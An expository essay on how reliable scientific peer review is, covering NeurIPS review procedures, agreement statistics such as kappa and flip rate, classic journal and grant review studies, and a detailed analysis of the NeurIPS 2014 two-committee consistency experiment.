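# How reliable scientific peer review is, and what that means for judging AI research

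## How peer review works, and why research quality has no yes-or-no test

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal publishes it, a conference accepts it or a funding body pays for it. It is the main way scientists sort good research from bad, and people far from the field rely on its verdicts. Hiring committees count papers in respected venues, and journalists tend to treat publication as a sign that a finding is sound. All of this assumes that reviewers can tell good research from bad when nothing outside their own judgment checks the answer. Researchers have studied whether reviewers can do this since at least the 1970s, first by examining journals and grant panels and later by running experiments on the large conferences where machine learning researchers publish.

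### One paper's way through a conference

NeurIPS, the annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the largest of these conferences. Its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 main-track submissions that year, up from 9,467 in 2020. The conference accepted 5,290 of them, or 24.52%. It had 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs (senior committee members who weigh a paper's reviews and recommend a decision) and 199 senior area chairs, who oversee the area chairs.

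Suppose a doctoral student and two colleagues submit a paper on a new way to train neural networks. Under the NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook, they upload one anonymous file with at most nine pages of main text. Proofs and experimental details can follow in an appendix. They must also fill in a checklist on matters such as reproducibility, and they may add their code. Reviewers do not see the authors' names and stay anonymous themselves.

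Reviewers bid for the papers they want to read, and the organisers assign papers using the bids and matching software. A submission usually goes to three or four reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the programme in 2014, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the minimum that year was three. Each reviewer summarises the paper, describes its strengths and weaknesses, and asks the authors questions. The reviewer then rates it from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

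Reviewers also rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. A 3, "fairly confident", means the reviewer did not carefully check the mathematics and other details. Reviewers do not have to read the appendix, where authors often put their proofs. NeurIPS (2026) also planned a trial in 2026 that would let some reviewers consult a language model on some of the papers they reviewed.

Next the area chair writes a provisional assessment, or meta-review, before the authors have replied. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) describes this step as new that year. If the decision is still open, the area chair lists the questions that will determine it. The handbook's examples are an incorrect proof that invalidates the main theorem and a missing comparison with an important existing method. In 2026 the authors had from July 27 to August 3 to reply, and NeurIPS (2026) confirmed in its July newsletter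 that they could report new results. The reviewers and the area chair then discuss the paper where the authors can't see, and reviewers may change their scores. Finally the area chair writes another meta-review and goes through the decision with a senior area chair, and the program chairs discuss the harder cases.

No formula turns the scores into the decision. NeurIPS tells area chairs not to dwell on the numbers and to judge each review by its quality rather than by the reviewer's stated confidence, which "may be more a measure of personality". Area chairs rarely overrule unanimous reviewers, and when they do, they must justify the decision as thoroughly as a full review. NeurIPS reports that in 2025 many area chairs argued for papers that reviewers had marked down, and the program chairs often sided with them. Other papers were rejected despite high ratings because an area chair found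 a serious problem that the reviewers had missed. The chairs also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion, so a final score does not always reflect what the reviewer thought.

### What a yes-or-no test requires

A claim in arithmetic, by contrast, is easy to check. Anyone can test the claim that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97 by multiplying the two numbers, and the result is the same whoever does it. The check stays quick even for products so large that no computer could find their factors. Formal proofs have the same property. A mathematician writes the proof in a language precise enough for a machine, and a program called a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows from the rules.

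Multiplication and the proof checker are both verification predicates, rules that return yes or no on whether a piece of work meets its specification. Such a rule needs a specification fixed in advance and a procedure that anyone can carry out without forming an opinion. Its answer covers only the specification. A proof checker can establish that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to decide whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant and whether the theorem was worth proving.

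There is no yes-or-no test for whether a paper deserves acceptance. A conference could accept every paper whose scores average 4 or more, but that rule would test only the scores, not whether they follow the paper's merit. The score definitions also leave much to the reviewer's judgment. At NeurIPS, both a 4 (borderline accept) and a 3 (borderline reject) describe a "technically solid paper", and both definitions mention limited evaluation as an example of a reason to reject. They differ only in whether the reasons to accept outweigh the reasons to reject, and the handbook assigns no weights to those reasons.

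### Which parts of the four criteria come close to a check

Most venues ask for some version of soundness (which NeurIPS calls quality), clarity, originality and significance. Parts of these qualities come close to having a yes-or-no test.

An error in a proof is the clearest example of a flaw that reviewers can check. Once a reviewer points to the line that fails, the other reviewers, the area chair and the authors can check it and will normally agree. An earlier paper with the same result can be checked in much the same way, so NeurIPS asks reviewers who object that a paper lacks novelty to supply references. But when reviewers find no error or earlier paper, that may only mean that nobody looked hard enough. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines for theory papers make correctness the primary criterion, yet reviewers "are not expected to verify every line". They should examine the core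 arguments closely enough to have a high level of confidence.

Soundness is harder to judge for experiments. Reviewers have to decide whether the evidence supports the claims, and no rule sets how many datasets or comparisons are enough. Clarity depends on the reader. Under the guidelines, a superbly written paper lets an expert reproduce its results. Someone could test that by trying to reproduce them, but this would take far more work than a review.

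Originality depends partly on what the community already believes. NeurIPS illustrates this with a hypothetical negative result, that a linear classifier (a model that separates two groups of data with a straight line or flat surface) cannot reproduce a curved boundary. This result matters a great deal, and an author could prove it rigorously and state it clearly, but it isn't original because readers either know it already or wouldn't be surprised by it. The same proof might have counted as original if readers had believed the opposite.

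When reviewers judge a paper's significance, they are largely predicting whether other researchers will use its ideas or build on them. This is hardest for work that is deliberately early. NeurIPS (2026) gives the 2017 paper on capsule networks, a new design of neural network, as a model Concept & Feasibility paper. The paper reported promising results on tasks built from a standard set of handwritten digits, did not try to explore the design's full range, and pointed out that recurrent networks had once been at a similar stage. A reviewer could verify the digit results, but the case for accepting the paper rested mostly on what later work might show.

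The standard also depends on the type of paper. Authors at NeurIPS in 2026 had to label their submission as one of five contribution types (General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility or Negative Results). Reviewers used the same form for all five but interpreted the criteria differently for each. For example, a theory paper should not be marked down for having no experiments, while a use-inspired paper should address a need that people outside the conference already had. This seems a sensible way to treat different work fairly, but it means that a quality score of 3 means different things for different types of paper, and that authors have some influence over which standard applies to them.

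### Agreement and correctness

Because research quality has no yes-or-no test, researchers who study peer review mostly ask about its reliability, meaning how far independent judges of the same paper agree. Validity is how far a judgment tracks what it is meant to measure, such as a paper's real merit. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references. Their decisions would be highly reliable because they would match, but not at all valid because they would have nothing to do with quality.

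Low reliability limits how valid decisions can be, but high reliability does not guarantee that they are valid. Suppose every paper has a right decision and two committees disagree on 25% of papers. Exactly one committee is wrong about each of those papers, so their error rates add up to at least 25%, and on average each committee gets at least 12.5% of its decisions wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because both committees may have made the same mistake on other papers. To measure validity directly, a researcher needs to know which papers should have been accepted, and Cortes and Lawrence say they have no such record. Researchers usually rely on a stand-in such as later citations, which has faults of its own.

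Reviewers also make two kinds of error, and averaging their scores reduces only one of them. Noise is error that differs from one reviewer to the next. If a paper merits a 4 and three reviewers give it 3, 4 and 5, their errors cancel and the average is right. Errors won't always cancel exactly, but if individual scores scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of one point, the average of three scores has a standard deviation of about 0.58, and the average of twelve about 0.29. Shared bias is error that reviewers have in common. If all three reviewers mark the same paper down by a point because its subject is out of fashion, they give it 2, 3 and 4, and the average is 3. Twelve reviewers with the same bias would also average about 3, and the result would look more precise.

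The prejudice in this example is real. NeurIPS warns its area chairs that reviewers often treat papers on unfashionable subjects unfairly and favor mainstream approaches. Comparing two committees from the same community would not reveal this prejudice, because both would share it. In their statistical model of review scores, Cortes and Lawrence treat the part of a score that all reviewers have in common as the paper's objective quality, so a prejudice shared by all reviewers would be counted as quality. They also argue that, because some errors are inevitable, some variation in decisions may be preferable, since it can keep committees from rejecting the same type of paper every time.

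### How researchers measure agreement

The most direct way to measure the reliability of a whole conference's peer review is a consistency experiment, in which the organisers send the same submissions to two independent committees and compare their decisions. The simplest result is the disagreement rate, the share of all these papers that one committee accepts and the other rejects.

To interpret that number, one needs to know how often two committees would disagree by chance. If two committees each accept papers by lottery at the same rate, a, the probability that the first accepts a given paper and the second rejects it is a(1 − a), and the reverse is equally likely. The expected disagreement, or random baseline, is therefore 2a(1 − a). At the NeurIPS 2025 acceptance rate, this is about 37%. *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (Computer Vision Foundation,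 2026) reports that CVPR, a large computer vision conference, accepted 4,089 of 16,092 papers, which gives a baseline of about 38%. Two lotteries at either conference would therefore still agree on more than 60% of papers, mostly because both would reject most of them. Agreement by chance is higher at more selective venues, reaching 98% at an acceptance rate of 1%.

Accept precision is the share of one committee's accepted papers that the other committee also accepts. It leaves out the papers both committees reject, which can make up most of their agreement. The flip rate, which some authors call arbitrariness, is one minus accept precision. If each committee independently accepts a share a of papers at random, accept precision equals a and the flip rate equals 1 − a. Whenever both committees accept the same share a, the flip rate is the disagreement rate divided by 2a, so a modest disagreement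 rate can go with a large flip rate if few papers get in.

Kappa puts agreement on a common scale by subtracting what chance would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. When acceptance rates are equal, it is one minus the ratio of the disagreement rate to the rate expected by chance.

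An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Three conferences each send 200 papers through two committees. At each conference, the two committees agree on 150 papers, a raw agreement of 75%, but the conferences differ in how many papers each committee accepts.

| | Each committee accepts 100 (50%) | Each committee accepts 50 (25%) | Each committee accepts 30 (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
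| Both accept | 75 | 25 | 5 |
| Only the first accepts | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Only the second accepts | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Both reject | 75 | 125 | 145 |
| Raw agreement | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Disagreement rate | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Random baseline | 50% | 37.5% | 25.5% |
| Accept precision | 75% | 50% | 17% |
| Flip rate | 25% | 50% | 83% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

If two committees judge the same papers and agree on 75% of them, the meaning of that figure depends on how many papers they accept. When each accepts half, 75% agreement is well above chance. When each accepts 15%, it is almost exactly what random selection would produce, and each committee would have rejected five out of six papers the other accepted. A 25% acceptance rate with the same agreement is close to what Cortes and Lawrence found in their 2014 consistency experiment at NeurIPS, which the conference repeated in 2021.

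A practical drawback of accept precision is that it uses only the accepted papers. In the middle column, those are 50 of the 200 papers, so the standard error is about 7 percentage points. An observed accept precision of 50% would then be compatible with a true value from about 36% to 64%, and halving that range would take four times as many papers.

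## Studies of journal and grant review, from the 1970s to 2018

Researchers in other fields had studied peer review for decades before machine learning conferences tested theirs. Most of them compared the scores that different reviewers gave the same manuscript or grant proposal, which measures reliability. A few submitted papers whose quality they already knew something about, because the journal had published them before or because the researchers had put errors into them.

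### How far reviewers agree

The best-known early result came from the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton, who studied the archives of the *Physical Review*, a leading physics journal. They reported in 1971 that two referees of the same paper rarely disagreed outright about whether to publish it. One explanation was that physicists share more theory than psychologists or sociologists do.

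Ten years later Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon published a much less comforting figure for proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in the United States. *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* (Harnad, 1985) describes and criticises their design. The researchers took 25 proposals that the NSF had funded and 25 it had rejected in each of three fields: chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences then sent all 150 to new reviewers, following the NSF's procedure for review by mail. Both rounds averaged between three and four reviewers per proposal. The researchers ranked each field's 50 proposals by the old scores and again by the new ones, and counted a reversal when a proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other.

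A quarter of the proposals were reversals. Cole, Cole and Simon concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on its qualities and the applicant's, and about half on the "luck of the reviewer draw". The halves come from a comparison with chance. Two random rankings would put 50% of proposals on opposite sides of the middle, so 25% is halfway between chance and perfect agreement, a kappa of 0.5.

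Harnad thought the word "reversal" misleading, since nobody had made a second funding decision. NSF officers choose from everything they receive, and he estimated from 1975 figures that they funded 36% to 41% of new proposals in these fields, not half. They also read the reviewers' written comments, and in economics they consulted a panel, which the repeat review did not include. The new reviewers knew that their scores would not count, and they scored about 7% lower. Harnad also argued that counting reversals gives no information beyond the correlations between the old and new average scores, which were 0.60 in chemical dynamics, 0.66 in economics and 0.62 in solid-state physics.

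He is right about the statistics, but the correlations lead to much the same place. If scores follow a bell curve, correlations of 0.60 to 0.66 would put 27% to 30% of proposals on opposite sides of the middle. They also show how little one reviewer's score reveals. If a single reviewer's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k reviewers is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With four reviewers, an average with a reliability of 0.60 to 0.66 implies that r is only about 0.3.

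Journal reviewers agree to about the same extent. Domenic Cicchetti surveyed studies of manuscript and grant review across disciplines in 1991. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) used his definition of reliability in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, which pooled 70 coefficients from 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Their main measure, the intraclass correlation, averaged 0.34. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between manuscripts rather than between reviewers of the same manuscript. In the studies that reported kappa instead, the average was 0.17.

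The true level of agreement may be lower still, because larger studies found less of it. In Bornmann and colleagues' model, reliability falls from 0.40 in a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 in a study of 500. They suspect that journals publish small studies of reviewer agreement mainly when the agreement looks high. When they gave large studies much more weight, the average reliability dropped to 0.23. By the formula above, the average score of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.47 if the single-reviewer figure is 0.23, compared with 0.61 if it is 0.34.

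Bornmann and colleagues found no difference in reviewer agreement between disciplines, which counts against the idea that scientists agree more in fields with more shared theory. They think that researchers in every field lack consensus about work at the frontier. Their comparison was limited, because only seven of its 44 coefficients came from the natural sciences. They also detected no effect of hiding authors' names, but only three coefficients came from journals known to do so.

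### Grant panels and the effect of discussion

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) found the least agreement, in a study of applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, they reproduced the agency's review process and examined how 43 reviewers scored and criticised the same set of 25 applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers in either the scores or the written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

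NIH reviewers score applications alone, then meet to discuss them. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa. Alpha for individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion, and within each panel it rose to 0.67 afterwards. Between the final scores of different panels, however, it was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Discussion brought the members of each panel closer together but did not make the panels agree with one another, so an observer at one meeting would have seen a reasonable consensus without knowing that a second panel would have reached a different one.

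Some of the disagreement came from the way reviewers used the scale. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. As the title indicates, the result is about telling good applications from great ones, and the same reviewers may still recognise poor ones. Agreement coefficients also fall when the items are similar in quality.

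Cicchetti concluded that grant reviewers agree much more about what does not deserve funding than about what does. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* (2016) similarly reported that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of the top ones. But much of this gap could be due to chance, because two reviewers who each picked a small share of the applications at random would also agree far more often on rejections than on selections.

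Some funders' reviewers agree more than this. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (2018), a review of the evidence, gives reliabilities of 0.19 to 0.23 for single reviewers in several studies, but also cites two studies that found higher agreement. One covered the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships and training grants. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (2015) reports that experts there agreed closely even before they met to discuss a proposal, possibly because the proposals were generally strong. If that is the reason, the agreement is less reassuring, because reviewers' scores will be close together whenever nearly every proposal earns a high score, even if the reviewers can't tell which proposals are better.

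### Published papers sent back to the same journals

If reviewers disagree this much, a journal might well reject a paper it had already published. Peters and Ceci tested this in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (1982). They chose 12 articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments, each from a different well-regarded journal. The journals rejected about 80% of submissions and let referees see authors' names. Peters and Ceci replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier.

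Of the 38 editors and reviewers who handled the papers, three recognised one of them. The journals rejected eight of the nine papers that went on to a full review. Sixteen of the 18 referees recommended rejection, often citing "serious methodological flaws".

According to Garfield's *Refereeing and Peer Review*, Peters and Ceci blamed a systematic bias against unknown authors and institutions. J. Scott Armstrong, a management researcher, agreed that this was the best explanation, but he noted in *Barriers to Scientific Contributions* (1982) that the result could also be due to chance, since one acceptance in nine (11%) is not significantly different from the journals' usual 20%. A journal that accepted 20% of papers at random would accept at most one of nine about 44% of the time.

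The details don't clearly favor either explanation. Both favorable referees had reviewed the same paper, which would happen one time in 17 if two favorable reports fell at random among nine pairs of referees, so something about that paper probably mattered. Armstrong thought it was the invented author's ordinary name, Wade Johnston, and his supposed employer, the University of North Dakota. Eight of nine professors at Armstrong's own school had picked that university as the most prestigious of six institutions in the study. But the journals rejected another paper supposedly from there, and Johnston's paper may just have been the best of the nine. Armstrong wanted someone to repeat the test at journals that hide authors' names, where bias against unknown authors could not cause rejections.

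A third reading is that the second set of referees was right and the original referees missed real flaws. But if a rejected paper's merit had not changed since it first appeared, one of its two verdicts must still have been wrong. The field might have moved on in the meantime, but referees would then probably have complained that the papers added nothing new, and Armstrong reports that none of the eight rejections gave that reason.

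Peters and Ceci deceived editors and referees, who spent time on sham submissions without having agreed to take part. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* (1982) printed the study with dozens of commentaries, one of which, "When we practice to deceive", discussed the study's ethics. The argument for the deception is that referees who knew about the test might have read more carefully than usual, and Peters and Ceci wanted to observe review as it normally happens.

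Their promise of confidentiality to some of the journals caused a more lasting problem. It prevented them from saying which papers they had used or publishing the referees' reports, so other researchers could not check the data or judge whether the criticisms were fair. Armstrong, who otherwise admired the study, asked how readers could be sure it had taken place at all.

To test whether the result was surprising, he described the study to 22 professors as a proposal and asked them to predict the outcome. Fourteen of them were editors or associate editors at leading journals. The professors expected the journals to do far better than they did.

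| | Average prediction | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that editors or referees recognised | 66% | 25% |
| Reviewed papers that journals rejected | 42% | 89% |
| Rejections on the ground that the paper added nothing new | 46% | 0% |

### Errors planted in manuscripts

The Peters and Ceci study could not show which verdicts were mistaken, because nobody knew how good the resubmitted papers were. Medical researchers avoided this problem by planting errors in a manuscript and counting how many each reviewer reported.

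Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, tested whether hiding the authors' names from reviewers or requiring reviewers to sign their reports improves reviews. They added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers and randomly assigned them to different conditions. They received 221 reports, which commented on an average of two weaknesses. Group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1, and neither hiding the names nor requiring a signature made a significant difference. But reviewers who could not see the authors' names were less likely to recommend rejection.

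Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a larger test in 2008 with reviewers from the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. They used three papers reporting randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, they put nine major and five minor errors into the papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each one. Reviewers found on average between 2.58 and about 3 of the nine major errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that the researchers invited 607 reviewers and that the average was 2.6 major errors.

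The low score is striking because these parts of a paper come closest to having a yes-or-no test. The guide tells reviewers of a trial to check whether the researchers allocated patients at random, whether they concealed the allocation, and whether the groups were similar at the start. Two readers who check the methods section for these things will usually agree. Since reviewers still missed most of the errors, the lack of a yes-or-no test for research quality explains only part of why peer review fails. A check helps only if someone carries it out, and an unpaid reviewer with a few hours to spare may not.

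The counts may make reviewers look worse than they are. A reviewer who finds two fatal flaws can recommend rejection and has little reason to list seven more, and some reviewers may have noticed problems they thought too small to mention. But an editor judging whether a paper is sound sees only the problems that reviewers report.

A journal also uses more than one reviewer, and different reviewers may catch different errors. If each reviewer finds 2.6 of the nine major errors independently of the others, three reviewers would together find about 5.7 and miss more than three. They would find fewer if some errors are harder to see, so that most reviewers find the same ones.

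### Whether reviewers are supposed to disagree

The idea that reviewers catch different things is also the main defence of low agreement. An editor may choose a statistician and a cardiologist to review a paper that applies a new statistical method to heart disease. If the statistician finds the method faulty and the cardiologist finds the question important, their scores will differ, but both may be right, and the editor learns more than two statisticians would have told them. Bornmann and colleagues quote John Bailar, who held that too much agreement is a sign that a journal has chosen reviewers who duplicate each other. They also quote Liv Langfeldt, who argued that low agreement on a panel may show that its members represent a wide range of views on what makes research valuable. Harnad, who dealt with disagreeing referees himself as editor of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, thought some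 disagreement was essential to science and objected to Cole, Cole and Simon treating it as randomness.

This defence is plausible for any single pair of reviewers, but the evidence suggests that differences in expertise explain only a little of the disagreement. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found that pairs with more expertise agreed about which applications to fund no more often than pairs with less. In the largest test, *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to see whether agreement depended on factors including how similar, experienced or expert the reviewers were. In their *Registered report protocol*, published before the analysis, they had accepted that disagreement caused by different expertise is to some extent desirable. Several of the factors had a statistically significant effect,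 but most of the effects were small. Records of this kind measure expertise crudely, so they could miss the particular contrast an editor had in mind when pairing two reviewers.

The defence also applies only to disagreement among reviewers who serve together. If an editor or panel chair chooses people with complementary knowledge, each group as a whole should cover what matters about a paper. Two groups chosen this way should then mostly reach the same decisions, even if the members of each group disagree among themselves. In the NIH study, the panels' final scores agreed no better than chance, although 43 reviewers make up only a few panels and the applications may have been close in quality. In the NSF study, where each group was three or four people who never met, the two sets of average scores correlated at about 0.6. That is well above chance, but a quarter of the proposals still fell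 on opposite sides of the funding line.

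## The NeurIPS 2014 experiment with two committees

In the NSF study, the second group of reviewers scored the proposals but made no decisions. Cortes and Lawrence, the program chairs of NeurIPS in 2014, went further and had two separate committees review and decide on about a tenth of the submissions, to learn what would happen to a paper if its review were repeated independently. In early discussions, most people called this the NIPS experiment because the conference then abbreviated its name to NIPS.

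### How the chairs set it up

NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014 and had 1,474 active reviewers and 92 area chairs. *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*, a talk by Lawrence, describes the design. The chairs picked 170 submissions at random and divided the program committee into two halves. They assigned reviewers to the halves at random, except for some people they placed by hand so that both halves had experts in all the conference's subjects. Both halves reviewed the 170 papers, and only one half reviewed each of the other submissions. Four of the 170 dropped out before the end, leaving 166.

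The review was otherwise normal. Most reviewers had four papers each and scored their quality from 1 to 10. A 6 meant that the paper was marginally above the acceptance threshold and that "leaving it out of the program would be no great loss". After the usual replies and discussion, the chairs settled the decisions in a week of teleconferences. According to *The NIPS Experiment* (Price, 2014), the conference accepted any duplicated paper that either committee had accepted, so that the test would not disadvantage authors.

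The reviewers did not know which papers were duplicates, but the area chairs did. The program chairs told the area chairs to give these papers no special treatment, though Lawrence admits that the area chairs may have favored them slightly. The two committees accepted 25% and 26% of the duplicated papers, and the conference accepted 23% of the rest. That gap of two or three percentage points could easily be due to chance.

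Before reviewing began, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence predicted 20%. Both forecasts implied a lot of randomness. Two lotteries that each accepted 22.5% of papers, roughly the conference's acceptance rate, would disagree on only 35%. For two committees with that acceptance rate to disagree on 25% of papers, each must reject more than half of the papers the other accepts, and even 20% disagreement means each rejects 44% of them. SciCast, a public prediction market, also invited forecasts from anyone. The question, in SciCast's *Can you predict the degree of consistency of NIPS reviewers?* (2014), did not give the acceptance rate, so many forecasters may not have realised what their answer implied.

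### What the two committees decided

| | First committee accepts | First committee rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second committee accepts | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Second committee rejects | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers (25.9%), so Cortes's forecast was almost exactly right. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 62 (37.5%) and agreed to accept about 10, instead of the actual 22.

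The second committee accepted 22 of the 43 papers that the first committee accepted, an accept precision of 51%. The first committee accepted 22 of the 44 papers that the second accepted, or 50%. Random selection would have given about 26%. The committees agreed more often about rejections. A paper that one committee rejected had an 82% to 83% chance of rejection by the other, compared with about 74% under random selection.

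At the committees' actual acceptance rates, chance alone would produce 38.7% disagreement. Kappa is therefore 1 − 25.9/38.7, or about 0.33.

These figures are uncertain because the sample had only 166 papers, and only the 65 that at least one committee accepted affect accept precision. *NIPS Experiment Analysis* (2015), a post by Lawrence, estimates that between 38% and 64% of the conference's accepted papers would be accepted again if the organisers reran it, with an average of 51%. Lawrence started by treating every mix of the three possible outcomes (both committees accept, one accepts, neither accepts) as equally likely. He then updated that assumption with the observed counts of 22, 43 and 101, and drew 10,000 samples from the result. The range excludes the 25% expected if papers were accepted at random, but it is too wide to show whether a rerun would accept a minority or a clear majority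 of the same papers.

### Whether most accepted papers would fail a second review

At the conference, the chairs announced that the committees had disagreed on about 26% of papers. Price, a theoretical computer scientist in the audience, thought most people had misunderstood the number. He reasoned that if each committee had aimed to accept 22.5% of the 166 papers, it would have taken 37 or 38. The 43 disagreements meant that one committee had accepted 21 papers that the other rejected, and the other had accepted 22. Each committee would therefore have rejected about 57% of the papers the other accepted (95% confidence interval 40% to 75%). Committees choosing at random would have rejected 77.5%. Most people Price had talked to expected the figure to be about 30%.

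John Langford, a machine learning researcher and former program chair of another large conference, made the same argument in a post, *The NIPS experiment*. He called the flip rate "arbitrariness" and put it at about 60%, compared with about 78% for pure chance. He concluded that a second review would have rejected between half and two-thirds of the accepted papers, and that the result was "mostly arbitrary".

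Both calculations assumed too low an acceptance rate for the duplicated papers. A third post, also called *The NIPS Experiment* (2014), worked backwards from Price's analysis to estimate that about 16 papers were accepted by both committees and 107 by neither. The real numbers were 22 and 101. Each committee had accepted 43 or 44 papers, about six more than Price assumed, which lowers the flip rate from 57% to about 50%. So the claim that most accepted papers would fail a second review goes a little beyond the evidence, although Price's and Langford's estimates are both within the margin of error.

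They were right that the disagreement rate understated the problem for anyone interested in the accepted papers. The two committees disagreed on about one paper in four, which is the rate that matters to an author submitting a paper. But readers of the conference programme see only accepted papers, and the other committee would have rejected about half of those.

Langford did not think conferences should aim to eliminate arbitrariness, since a fixed rule that ignored quality would do that. He also pointed out that accepting fewer papers would almost certainly make decisions more arbitrary. He thought the result should comfort new authors whose papers are rejected. Price concluded that universities should rethink how much weight they give conference acceptances in hiring and tenure decisions.

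Boaz Barak, another theoretical computer scientist, objected to the assumption that each paper has a single quality score and a committee should find every paper above some threshold. In *Quick comments on the NIPS experiment* (2014), he argued that papers have different qualities, which can't be compared and appeal to different people. A committee has to put together a varied and stimulating programme, which is inherently subjective, so he was not surprised that two committees chose differently. He would have worried about groupthink if they had agreed on everything. He also thought conferences have an advantage over journals here, because a rejected author gets a new committee every six months or year, while a journal's editors tend to stay for a long time.

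A comment under Barak's post, evidently by one of the program chairs, supports part of this view. The chairs went through the papers on which the committees disagreed, mainly to check whether one committee had rejected a paper for a fatal flaw that the other had missed. They found no such case, and the differences in scores seemed to reflect the reviewers' subjective opinions. Both committees might still have missed the same errors, and the *BMJ* experiment with planted errors suggests that this is common.

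Even if Barak is right, Price's advice to universities still holds. A hiring committee that counts conference papers treats each acceptance as evidence about the paper. If another equally qualified committee would have rejected half of those papers, each acceptance is weak evidence, whether the reason is careless reviewing or a legitimate difference in taste.

### Sure rejections, sure acceptances and coin tosses

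Several people proposed models of the review process that could explain these results. In the simplest, which Price suggested, the committees reliably reject the worse half of the submissions and toss a coin for each of the others.

*Arbitrariness of peer review* (François, 2015) turned this idea into a Bayesian analysis. In its model, a share x of submissions meets basic criteria such as novelty, clarity and correctness. Each committee accepts a paper that meets them with probability y and rejects all others. The acceptance rate is then xy and the flip rate is 1 − y. François used the early figures, a flip rate of 60% and an acceptance rate of 22.5%, which give y = 40% and x = 56%. His 95% interval for x ran from 34% to 83%. He concluded that NeurIPS should accept close to 56% of submissions, because it would then accept every paper that met the criteria and the arbitrariness would nearly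 vanish.

The model fits the published table even better. Suppose both committees always reject the same 80 of the 166 papers (48%), and each tosses a fair coin for the other 86. On average, both would accept a quarter of those 86 (21.5 papers), exactly one would accept half (43), and neither would accept the remaining quarter, which makes 101.5 papers with the 80 certain rejections. The actual numbers were 22, 43 and 101.

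This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a nearly opposite model fits just as well. In that model, no paper is sure to be rejected. Both committees always accept the same 10.5% of papers, about 17 of the 166, and each accepts any other paper with a probability of 17.6%. The expected counts are again 22, 43 and 101. Price had already shown, with his own figures, that the result could also come from a few sure acceptances and a lottery for everything else.

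A model in which quality varies continuously, so that no paper is certain to be accepted or rejected, can give the same expected counts as before. Each committee's score for a paper is the paper's quality plus some random error, and the committee accepts the highest-scoring 26%. The expected counts match if the scores follow a bell curve and the two committees' scores have a correlation of about 0.53.

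| | Both accept | One accepts | Neither accepts | Chance that a third committee accepts a paper both accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 22 | 43 | 101 | unknown |
| Lottery for all papers | 11.4 | 64.2 | 90.4 | 26% |
| 48% sure rejections, fair coin for the rest | 21.5 | 43.0 | 101.5 | 50% |
| 10.5% sure acceptances, 17.6% chance for the rest | 22.0 | 43.0 | 101.0 | 83% |
| Continuous quality plus error | 22.0 | 43.0 | 101.0 | 64% |

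All three models fit because two committees' decisions give very little information about how the chance of acceptance varies between papers. Suppose a committee accepts each paper with a probability p that can differ between papers, and the two committees decide independently. The average of p across all papers is the acceptance rate, and the average of p² is the share of papers that both committees accept. These two averages determine the whole expected table, so any mixture of strong, weak and borderline papers with an average p of 0.262 and an average p² of 0.133 would produce the same table.

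A third committee would help to separate the models, as the last column shows. If the coin-toss model were right, the third committee would accept only half of the papers that the first two had both accepted, because those papers had been lucky twice. If the first two had been reliably recognising a small group of excellent papers, the third would accept most of the papers they had both accepted. With only 22 papers accepted by both, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points, so the test could separate these two extremes but could not easily distinguish either from continuous quality.

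François ran a similar comparison himself by adding a group of sure acceptances to his model. In the best version, 5% of the papers that met the criteria were sure acceptances, but the data favored it over the original by a factor of only 1.31. Cortes and Lawrence, who also followed the papers' later citations, concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. This conclusion is closest to the coin-toss model.

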